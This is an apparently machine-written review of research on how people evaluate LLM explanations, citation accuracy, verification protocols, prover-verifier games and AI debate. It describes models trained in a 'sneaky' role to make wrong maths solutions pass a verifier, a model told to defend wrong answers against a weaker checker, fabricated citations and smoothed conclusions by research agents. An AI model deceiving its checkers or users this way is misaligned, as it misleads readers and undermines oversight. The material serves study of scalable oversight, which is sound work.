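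In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive wording had less effect than they expected. They gave 320 people a prediction by GPT-4o about a person, along with a table of facts about that person. Half the participants judged whether a student would pass a course, and half judged whether someone's income was above a certain level. Some got no explanation of the prediction, while others read one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

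None of the explanations changed people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it, though Marusich and colleagues had expected accuracy to fall as the wording became more persuasive. Neutral explanations made people follow the predictions more often. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase in the explanation groups came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive style had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggeration put people off.

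Fok and Weld's theory would predict that explanations help little here. Parents' education and hours of study make a pass more or less likely, but they don't determine the result. Even an accurate explanation that a student rarely studies doesn't let a reader verify that the student will fail.

### Tone and jargon

A conversational tone can also make false information seem more credible. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar, 477 people believed they were helping to test a new health assistant, which gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. A button for checking the answer reduced trust, but only among the people who clicked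 it.

The chatbot's information was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational tone also makes people more likely to believe true information. If it does, the tone makes people more trusting in general. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers. Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person, since some always did and others never did.

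People may even prefer misleading conversations. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people rated a model as more informative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

Jargon mainly improves people's opinion of explanations that are missing something. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One question was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light," only repeats what the reader wanted explained. People found it more satisfying when it also mentioned colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves.

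Cruz and Lombrozo found the same effect with invented terms, so it doesn't depend on knowing the words. Horizons' *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* quotes a version in which the candy contains "plotens". Readers seem to assume that the unfamiliar word stands for the missing step. When an explanation already described each step from crushing to light, jargon made it harder to understand and no more satisfying.

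Trusting technical terms isn't necessarily foolish, because they often come from people who know the subject. The participants were not told that a model had written the texts, so the findings apply to chatbots only by analogy. But the analogy is worrying. A model can produce any field's vocabulary on request, so its jargon is poor evidence that the rest of the explanation is right.

### Is any explanation better than none?

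If the mere presence of an explanation reassures people, one written for a different case should reassure them too. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of the forecasts and then stood in for human readers, so the results can only suggest how people might respond.

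The stand-in readers estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 45.0 per cent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 per cent with the proper explanation, and 45.8 per cent with an explanation of another week's forecast. These differences could be due to chance. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the proper one, and 3.90 with the wrong week's. The wrong week's explanation therefore raised confidence almost as much as the proper one, but both increases were tiny, and the smaller was on the edge of significance (p = 0.051).

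The effect was larger when the researchers fed the forecasting program distorted data, with unusually low consumption for cold weeks and unusually high consumption for warm ones. The stand-in readers recognised 30 per cent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no explanation, but only 15 per cent when they had one. The explanations described how the program had used the distorted figures but presented those figures as normal, so they could be faithful to the program's calculation and still leave readers unaware of the problem.

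A human reader might do better, since most people know that heating takes more electricity in winter. But the example shows how a fluent account can make strange data seem normal. Lukassen and colleagues found that the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of five tasks.

### Feeling that one understands

People can also feel that they understand something when their understanding hasn't been tested. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how programs had reached their decisions, some with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The explanations raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. These increases were largest among people with the least experience of such charts.

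The study measured how well people felt they understood the programs, but not whether they were right. That difference matters with charts, because the language model that Feustel and colleagues tested sometimes read a chart the wrong way round, and lay readers didn't rate it lower for accuracy. Such an explanation could make people feel they understand a chart while teaching them the opposite of what it shows.

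A feeling of understanding is sometimes accurate, however. Marusich and colleagues describe an earlier study by Martens and colleagues, in which people read stories that a model had written about a program's decisions. On an objective measure, they understood the program's reasoning much better than people who had only the technical output. Yet they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions. People can understand how a program reached a decision without knowing whether the decision is right.

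Cruz and Lombrozo found that people noticed the gap in a circular explanation when they had to fill it themselves. After reading such an explanation, people tried to explain the phenomenon and then rated the original explanation again. This roughly halved the extra satisfaction that jargon had produced. Answering a follow-up question that required the missing step reduced it by about two-fifths.

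This method exposes gaps in an explanation, but not necessarily errors. Someone who wrongly believes that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun can explain this to a friend without getting stuck, because the explanation has no gaps.

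## How can a reader check an explanation, and how much checking is enough?

Readers can check an explanation by opening its sources, redoing its calculations, testing its predictions, running its code, or verifying its proof with a proof-checking program. Most everyday explanations offer only sources, and in a 2026 audit of leading models, the cited page supported the claim 39 to 77 per cent of the time. The number of checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose a falsehood. Five checks can be enough for a matrix calculation, but nobody knows how many most everyday explanations need. Checking statements one at a time doesn't reveal what an explanation leaves out.

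### Five kinds of check

Suppose a tenant asks a model how much notice she has to give, and the model answers that clause 14 of her lease requires one month. She can read clause 14 to check that the model described it correctly, but clause 22 might make an exception for her, or the law might override the lease. Reading a source shows whether it supports the claim, but not whether the source is right or whether other sources matter too.

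A calculation is often easier to check by a different method than to repeat. A model's explanation might give the monthly payment on a £10,000 loan, at 6 per cent a year over five years, as £193.33. The formula for the payment is awkward, but a borrower with a spreadsheet can start from £10,000, add half a per cent interest each month, subtract the payment, and see whether the debt is close to zero after 60 months. This check would reveal an error in the payment but not in the interest rate.

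Checking a prediction tests an explanation only against rivals that lead to a different prediction. For example, Christmas falls in summer in Australia, which counts against the idea that summer comes when the whole Earth is closer to the Sun, but not against the idea that it comes when the Earth's tilt brings one half closer.

If a model tells a programmer that her code crashes whenever a file is empty, she can test this in seconds by running the code on an empty file. The test covers only the inputs she tries, and a crash doesn't prove that the model has found the cause, since the code may also crash on files that aren't empty.

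The strictest check is a formal proof that a program can verify step by step, so the reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, the formal statement may not match the claim the reader cares about, and a proof can pass without anyone understanding why the theorem holds.

### Do cited pages support the claims?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, raises three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the reader wants to do.

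Models that answer from memory often invent sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates between 10 and 98 per cent. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3 per cent of responses were fabricated and 31.8 per cent were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five graders collected 2,736 references on orthopaedic questions. About 7 per cent were fabricated, but only 49 per cent were free of errors. The most common error was a wrong identification number in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. This is a minor problem if the title is right, because the reader can search for it.

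A source may be real and still not support the claim it is cited for. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* examined 25 papers that Gemini cited in answers about knee injuries, and found that 23 supported what Gemini wrote. In one of the other two cases, Gemini presented as fact a sentence that was labelled as a hypothesis in the cited paper. A reader who searched the paper for that sentence would have found it, but might not have noticed the label.

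*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international audits of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries judged answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent had major accuracy errors. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of Gemini's answers and in less than 25 per cent of each of the other assistants' answers. These figures count answers rather than citations, so a single bad source could be enough for an answer to be counted as having a sourcing problem.

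Research tools search the web and write long reports with many citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions that required several sources. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it. The table gives five of their results.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
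|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of facts supported by the cited pages fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4, and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the fact.

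The grading behind these rates may have been somewhat too harsh. A language model did it, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. They also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have been meant only for the last one. But readers can't tell which sentences a citation covers either. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found a similar problem in earlier search and research tools, whose listed sources didn't support large fractions of their statements.

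Some pages support a claim but are poor evidence for it. A shop's page, for example, may well support the claim that its product works. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* classified 3,081 links that Microsoft's Copilot gave in answers about dietary supplements. It put 72.7 per cent in a group it called unverified, which included blogs, social media and shops. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of research tools, says that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

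Checking every source would also take a long time. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that answers from four AI search engines cited between 7 and 15 sources on average, so at two minutes per page, checking one answer would take about 15 to 30 minutes. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Professionals may not be much more careful. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a survey in which 87 per cent of researchers said they always verify citations from AI, but 42 per cent copied reference entries without checking them.

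Readers can trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they don't open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

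### Confidence labels and source icons

If people rarely open sources, a label might help them see when they should. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to one of three questions: how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or what dose of a blood-pressure drug doctors recommend. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with matching wording, or no indicator. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and, separately, whether the confidence was high or low.

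People who saw a confidence signal rated right answers 3.77 for accuracy on a five-point scale and wrong answers 3.62. Answers marked as high confidence also scored 3.77, and those marked as low confidence scored 3.62. The signal was unrelated to whether an answer was right, but it affected ratings as much as correctness did. The type of indicator mattered less. Before people knew whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with a confidence label or source icons than with a percentage, by at most 0.16 standard deviations.

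After the researchers told everyone whether the answer had been right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on people's trust or their overall impression of the chatbot. Trust rose by about half a point on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong.

Unsurprisingly, people ignore a clue once they know the answer. Outside an experiment, nobody tells them the answer, so they may act on their first impression. We also learn little from the study about the value of sources that people read, because participants saw only a screenshot and couldn't open anything.

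Users can also misunderstand confidence figures. When the researchers interviewed eight AI users, some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. In a separate survey of 1,000 users, asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for other information online or reviewed the sources.

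### A review in which passed checks add up

A reader who relies on a confidence label is trusting one more output of the same system. Zhang and colleagues ask instead how a person could use checks alone to decide whether to accept a claim, without knowing how the model produced it. They adapt the interactive proof from computer science. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines this as an exchange in which a prover with unlimited computing power argues for a claim, and a verifier with much less power questions the prover and decides whether to accept it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) distinguishes soundness errors, in which the verifier accepts a false claim, from completeness errors, in which the verifier rejects an honest proof of a true one.

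In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that performs every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues put a person in its place, who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. Their main example is a model that draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The review works like this:

1. The organiser writes a complete list of requirements before she questions the model. Each speaker and room must be available, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. The schedule stays fixed from then on.
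2. She draws one requirement at random, for example that Lee's two sessions don't overlap, and asks the model for the relevant entries.
3. She compares the entries with the original records. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the schedule immediately.
4. If the check passes, she adds to her evidence and draws again.
5. She accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance. If she runs out of time first, she rejects it, although she hasn't shown that it contains a conflict.

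The recorded times overlap regardless of what the model writes about Lee, so the organiser doesn't need to trust the model.

To calculate how much a passed check is worth, let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the organiser performs a check correctly. Allowing for her mistakes, a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

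r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The reader's evidence *M* starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/r. She accepts the claim when *M* reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5 per cent, the threshold is 20.

The soundness result is that, whatever the model does,

Pr(accept, if the claim is false) ≤ δ.

If the claim is false, *M* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and stakes all of it each round. The money is multiplied by 1/r with a probability of at most r and is otherwise lost, so on average it never increases. The chance of it ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, so the organiser can stop as soon as *M* reaches the threshold without increasing her risk.

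The completeness result concerns true claims. Let *a* be the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what a check needs, and suppose *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold within the time available. Then

Pr(accept, if the claim is true) ≥ (a × c)ᴷ.

Zhang and colleagues allow these chances to differ from check to check, and then multiply them together. Extra checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but each one also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

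### Twenty requirements

Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements, and for each check the organiser draws one at random from the full list, so she may draw the same one twice. If one requirement is violated, a single check misses it 95 per cent of the time, and *n* checks all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. If five are violated, the probability that *n* checks find none of them is 0.75ⁿ. The table shows how many checks she needs to bring this probability below 5 per cent if she makes no mistakes. The last column shows how often a schedule with no conflicts would pass that many checks if she performed each one correctly 98 per cent of the time.

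| Violated requirements | Checks needed | Chance of missing them all | A conflict-free schedule survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 59 | 4.8% | About 30% |
| 5 of 20 | 11 | 4.2% | About 80% |

The organiser doesn't know how many requirements are violated, so she has to plan for only one. She would also sometimes overlook the conflict even after drawing the right requirement, so she needs 60 passed checks for the guarantee. Even with checks this reliable, she could reject most good schedules. The figures in the last column are a worst case in assuming that every mistake makes a good schedule fail, but they also assume that the model always supplies the right records.

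She could avoid many of these rejections by looking again whenever a check fails. If her mistakes are independent, a good schedule would then pass about 98 per cent of the time, and she would need only 61 passed checks for the same guarantee against accepting a false one. But if she misreads a confusing entry once, she may well misread it the same way again.

With a list this short, she would do better to check all 20 requirements once than to draw at random. She would then miss a single conflict only if she made a mistake on that requirement, which happens 2 per cent of the time. A good schedule would pass about 67 per cent of the time, even if she checked nothing twice. Random draws make more sense when the list is too long to finish and a false claim would violate many of its requirements.

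When a long list may contain only one violation, the number of checks needed becomes impractically large. Zhang and colleagues consider a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who performs 90 per cent of checks correctly. She would need 332 passed checks if she drew every requirement at random, and 1,663 if she drew only a fifth of them at random and otherwise followed up whatever looked suspicious. The calculation assumes no benefit from her suspicions, however good they might be, because nobody can say how often they would lead her to a conflict.

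### Why five checks can be enough

A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 needs far fewer checks. It applies to matrices, which are grids of numbers that can be multiplied by a fixed rule. Suppose a model claims that the product of two matrices, A and B, is C. To check this without multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random list, *t*, of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *t*, then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by *t*. If C is correct, the two always match.

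Suppose a model multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model writes 51 instead of 50. There are four possible lists.

| Random list *t* | A × (B × *t*) | C × *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
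| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The error shows up whenever the second number in the list is a one, which is half the time. Freivalds showed that at least half of the possible lists reveal a wrong product, however large the matrices are and wherever the errors lie. The probability that five independent checks all miss a wrong product is therefore at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent.

This works because each check combines all the entries of C, so a single wrong entry affects half of the possible checks. In the schedule, a conflict affects only the check for that conflict. Testing a 20 by 20 product by recalculating entries picked at random would take 1,197 checks to bring the chance of missing a single wrong entry below 5 per cent.

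The test can also help a person who makes mistakes. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five of these checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 per cent, and a correct product passes at least 91 per cent of the time. With the same total effort, multiplying the matrices directly only guarantees a risk of at most 6.2 per cent, because a person is more likely to slip in one long task. However, the researchers assumed these error rates rather than measuring them. If direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as they assumed, it would meet both of their targets too.

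### Tests with models in place of people

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations between language models, with no human participants. One model gave an answer and argued for it, while another questioned the argument and decided whether to accept the answer. Most of the data came from an earlier study, *Trust but Verify* (2026). The questions came from two sets of difficult academic problems, GPQA Diamond and the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The table shows how often the checking model accepted the first answer unchanged.

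| Arguing model | Checking model | Questions | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | HLE | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 |

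On GPQA, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's right answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On the harder questions it accepted 25 per cent of the right answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. *Trust but Verify* attributes such failures to the checking model's lack of necessary knowledge. A human reader could have the same difficulty with an unfamiliar subject, and might question only the parts they half understand.

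Zhang and colleagues also had Sonnet deliberately defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 (6 per cent) when Sonnet was told only to argue for a wrong answer, and 18 (9 per cent) when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, but they apply only to these two strategies, while the soundness result covers every possible strategy.

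The simulations didn't test that result, because they didn't restrict the checking models' questions or apply a threshold. It is also unknown how reliably people can carry out the prescribed checks. Zhang and colleagues propose a study that would compare a single overall review with a series of smaller checks, giving people the same claim and the same total time for each.

### What everyday explanations lack

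To use this theory, a reader has to know how likely a check is to expose a falsehood. The organiser knows this because she has a complete list of requirements, and for Freivalds' test it has been proved. But suppose a model explains that a shop closed because its rent doubled, a competitor opened nearby and its owner fell ill, and a reader confirms all three facts. The explanation could still be wrong, because the shop may have closed over an unpaid tax bill. Nobody can say how likely the three checks were to reveal this, so the reader can't use them to calculate the probability that the explanation is right.

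Such checks are still worth making, because a false statement about the rent would be a good reason to distrust the explanation. But even a hundred true statements about the shop wouldn't establish why it closed unless some of them ruled out the other possible causes.

Omissions and misleading emphasis are especially hard to catch, because a reader can check every statement in the text and still miss them. In the schedule example, the organiser writes the list herself, so the model can't hide a conflict by leaving it out. But someone who goes through an explanation line by line can check only what the model included.

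Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured a common form of this problem. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower. In one example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. A paper it cited did show that people preferred the first method's images, but the first method scored lower on a test in the same paper. A reader who opened the paper to confirm the favourable result would have found it, and might have stopped there.

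To find such cases, the researchers used one AI agent to search each report's cited documents for support, and another to search them for limits and contradictions. A language model then rated each conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. Across four sets of questions, between 23 and 32 per cent of the conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, which the researchers regard as materially misleading. The range was 45 to 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. Language models made these judgements, so the differences between systems are more informative than the exact rates. One likely cause of smoothing is that models don't read enough of what they cite. Luna, for example, opened only 19 per cent of the pages it cited.

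Readers can use the same method on a small scale. When they open a cited paper, they can read its limitations section as well as the sentence that supports the claim. They can also list what an explanation should cover before they read it. A patient reading about a treatment might list its benefits, its harms, the alternatives, and whether the trials included people like them. If the explanation never mentions harms, the patient will notice, even if every sentence in it is true.

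## Can language models be trained to write explanations that are easier to check?

Language models can be trained to write explanations that are easier to check, at least for school maths. When researchers trained a large model to write solutions that a small model would accept, people given 45 seconds per solution also became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. However, the large model gained only about half the accuracy it could otherwise have gained. A newer method avoids that loss, but its inventors haven't tested it on human readers. Showing people an opposing argument by a second model has also helped them judge claims, though the headline figures overstate the improvement.

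### When only the answer counts

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model on school word problems by rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, because it solved each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging solutions from less heavily trained models.

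That reward does not encourage readable text. The researchers also wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader weaker than the author can easily follow and check the reasoning. People are too slow to judge every solution during training, so the researchers used a small model instead.

### The game, step by step

The large model is the prover and the small one is the verifier, which had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main experiment. The researchers know the right answer to every problem and train the two models on separate sets of problems.

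1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns from these examples to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover then practises in two roles, which its instructions call for equally often. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
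4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples. Both models return to their original weights, and the next round begins.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores no better than average earns −1, whatever its answer. The table shows the reward for solutions that score above average.

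| Role | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V′ | −V′ |
| Sneaky | −V′ | V′ |

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that counted the verifier's score only if the answer suited the role, but training went worse. Solutions written in the two roles soon differed in style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the sneaky style instead of the errors.

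### Why train a model to deceive?

In the sneaky role, the prover searches for wrong solutions that the verifier will accept, and each one that succeeds becomes a training example for the next round. Without this role, the verifier would learn only from mistakes that the prover makes while trying to solve the problem correctly. A prover under pressure to convince could then produce a kind of wrong solution that the verifier had never seen.

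The deceptions get subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint and split the cost equally. A gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. A sneaky solution from round three adds up the areas correctly, divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and concludes that each owes $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. The rest of the solution is sound, and a reader in a hurry could easily miss the error.

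The researchers also tested a prover without roles, rewarding it only for the verifier's score. The verifier still became somewhat harder to fool, but people were not significantly better at judging the solutions in later rounds. The human result comes from a pilot with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have distorted it. The case for the sneaky role therefore depends more on the argument than on evidence from human readers.

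### What happened to human readers

In the main test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions without a calculator or scratch paper. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, although the trained prover solved far more problems.

The model trained with the game still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. OpenAI says the game improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone, and a later paper reports accuracies of about 60 per cent with the game and 80 per cent with correctness training alone.

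The result is encouraging because training a model to write solutions that a small model could judge more easily also made them easier for people to judge, even though no person rated clarity during training. But the test measured whether people could spot wrong solutions, not whether they understood the right ones. The researchers also classed solutions as right or wrong by their final answers, so a rater who rejected a faulty argument for a right answer would apparently have been marked wrong. And the method needs problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained this way would also write checkable solutions in other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

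### Separating the solver from the explainer

The prover in this game has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving the two jobs to different models, and Kim and Lee (2026) tried this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a solver only to get correct answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution to make it easier to check.

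The translator also has two roles. The "faithful" translator must keep the solver's answer, while the "sneaky" translator is given the true answer and must argue for a different one. A translation counts as faithful if it keeps the final answer, even if its reasoning has nothing to do with how the solver found that answer.

The translator writes four versions of each solution. The researchers rescale the verifier's scores for these four versions to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call the rescaled score v′.

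| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its answer doesn't suit the role | −2 |
| Its answer suits the role, but v′ is 0 or less | −2 |
| Sneaky, v′ above 0 | v′ |
| Faithful, v′ above 0, solver was right | v′ |
| Faithful, v′ above 0, solver was wrong | −v′ |

The last row is meant to discourage the translator from making the solver's mistakes look good, but it does so only weakly. With four versions, v′ can't exceed about 1.7, so a convincing defence of a wrong answer is always penalised less than an unconvincing one, whose penalty is 2.

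Kim and Lee also prove a theorem about an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a way of judging and the translator responds as well as possible. Neither can gain by changing its strategy if and only if three conditions hold: the translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts the translator's text whenever that answer is right, and no text can get a wrong answer accepted.

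The theorem doesn't guarantee clear explanations, because its proof allows the verifier to be a perfect judge of answers, and such a verifier could look at the last line and ignore the explanation. Any pressure towards clarity has to come from the verifier's limitations, which the theorem leaves out. Kirchner and colleagues' results from varying the verifier's size are consistent with this. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. With a tiny one, at a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions were poor in both accuracy and readability.

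In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver and the translator were both versions of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The solver answered 57.0 per cent of 1,024 word problems correctly, and 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions were correct. In Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game, accuracy was only 22.3 per cent. This loss is much larger than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the models and settings differed. Kim and Lee add that a prover in the original game might also do better if it could reason privately before writing its solution.

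The legibility tax has disappeared, but mostly by design, since the solver never changes and the translator loses reward for altering its answer. Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, and Kim and Lee offer only sample translations as evidence. They say they did no experiments with people and list them as future work.

One of their samples gives reason for doubt. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. After eight rounds, the faithful translation gives 42 for yesterday and 126 for today, then states the answer, 168. The sneaky translation has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Neither shows the addition, so a reader has to do it to tell which answer is right. Kim and Lee nevertheless praise the faithful version for getting "straight to the point".

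### Giving the reader an opponent

Researchers can show the reader an argument against an explanation instead of rewriting it. In debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time.

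Early results favoured debate over a single adviser. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2023 experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, stronger advisers won more agreement and so made judges less accurate. But in both studies the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so part of debate's benefit may have come from the quotations. A 2024 study led by Kenton found that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

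More recent studies have tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The table breaks down the single-adviser sessions.

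| Person's first answer | Adviser's position | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18.9% |

When the adviser was wrong, it persuaded about half of the people who had started with the right answer to switch to a false one. However, real chatbots aren't deliberately wrong half the time. Across these sessions, people ended with the right answer 84 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If people trusted it just as much, an adviser that was right seven times in ten would therefore match the debates, and one that was right more often would beat them. Debate mainly protects people against an adviser that happens to be wrong, which is valuable because readers can't tell when it is wrong.

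Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but that group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and with roughly 90 people its final score is not clearly above 50 per cent. Confident participants were more often right. Among those in the debate and group-discussion experiments who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate, 74 per cent were right.

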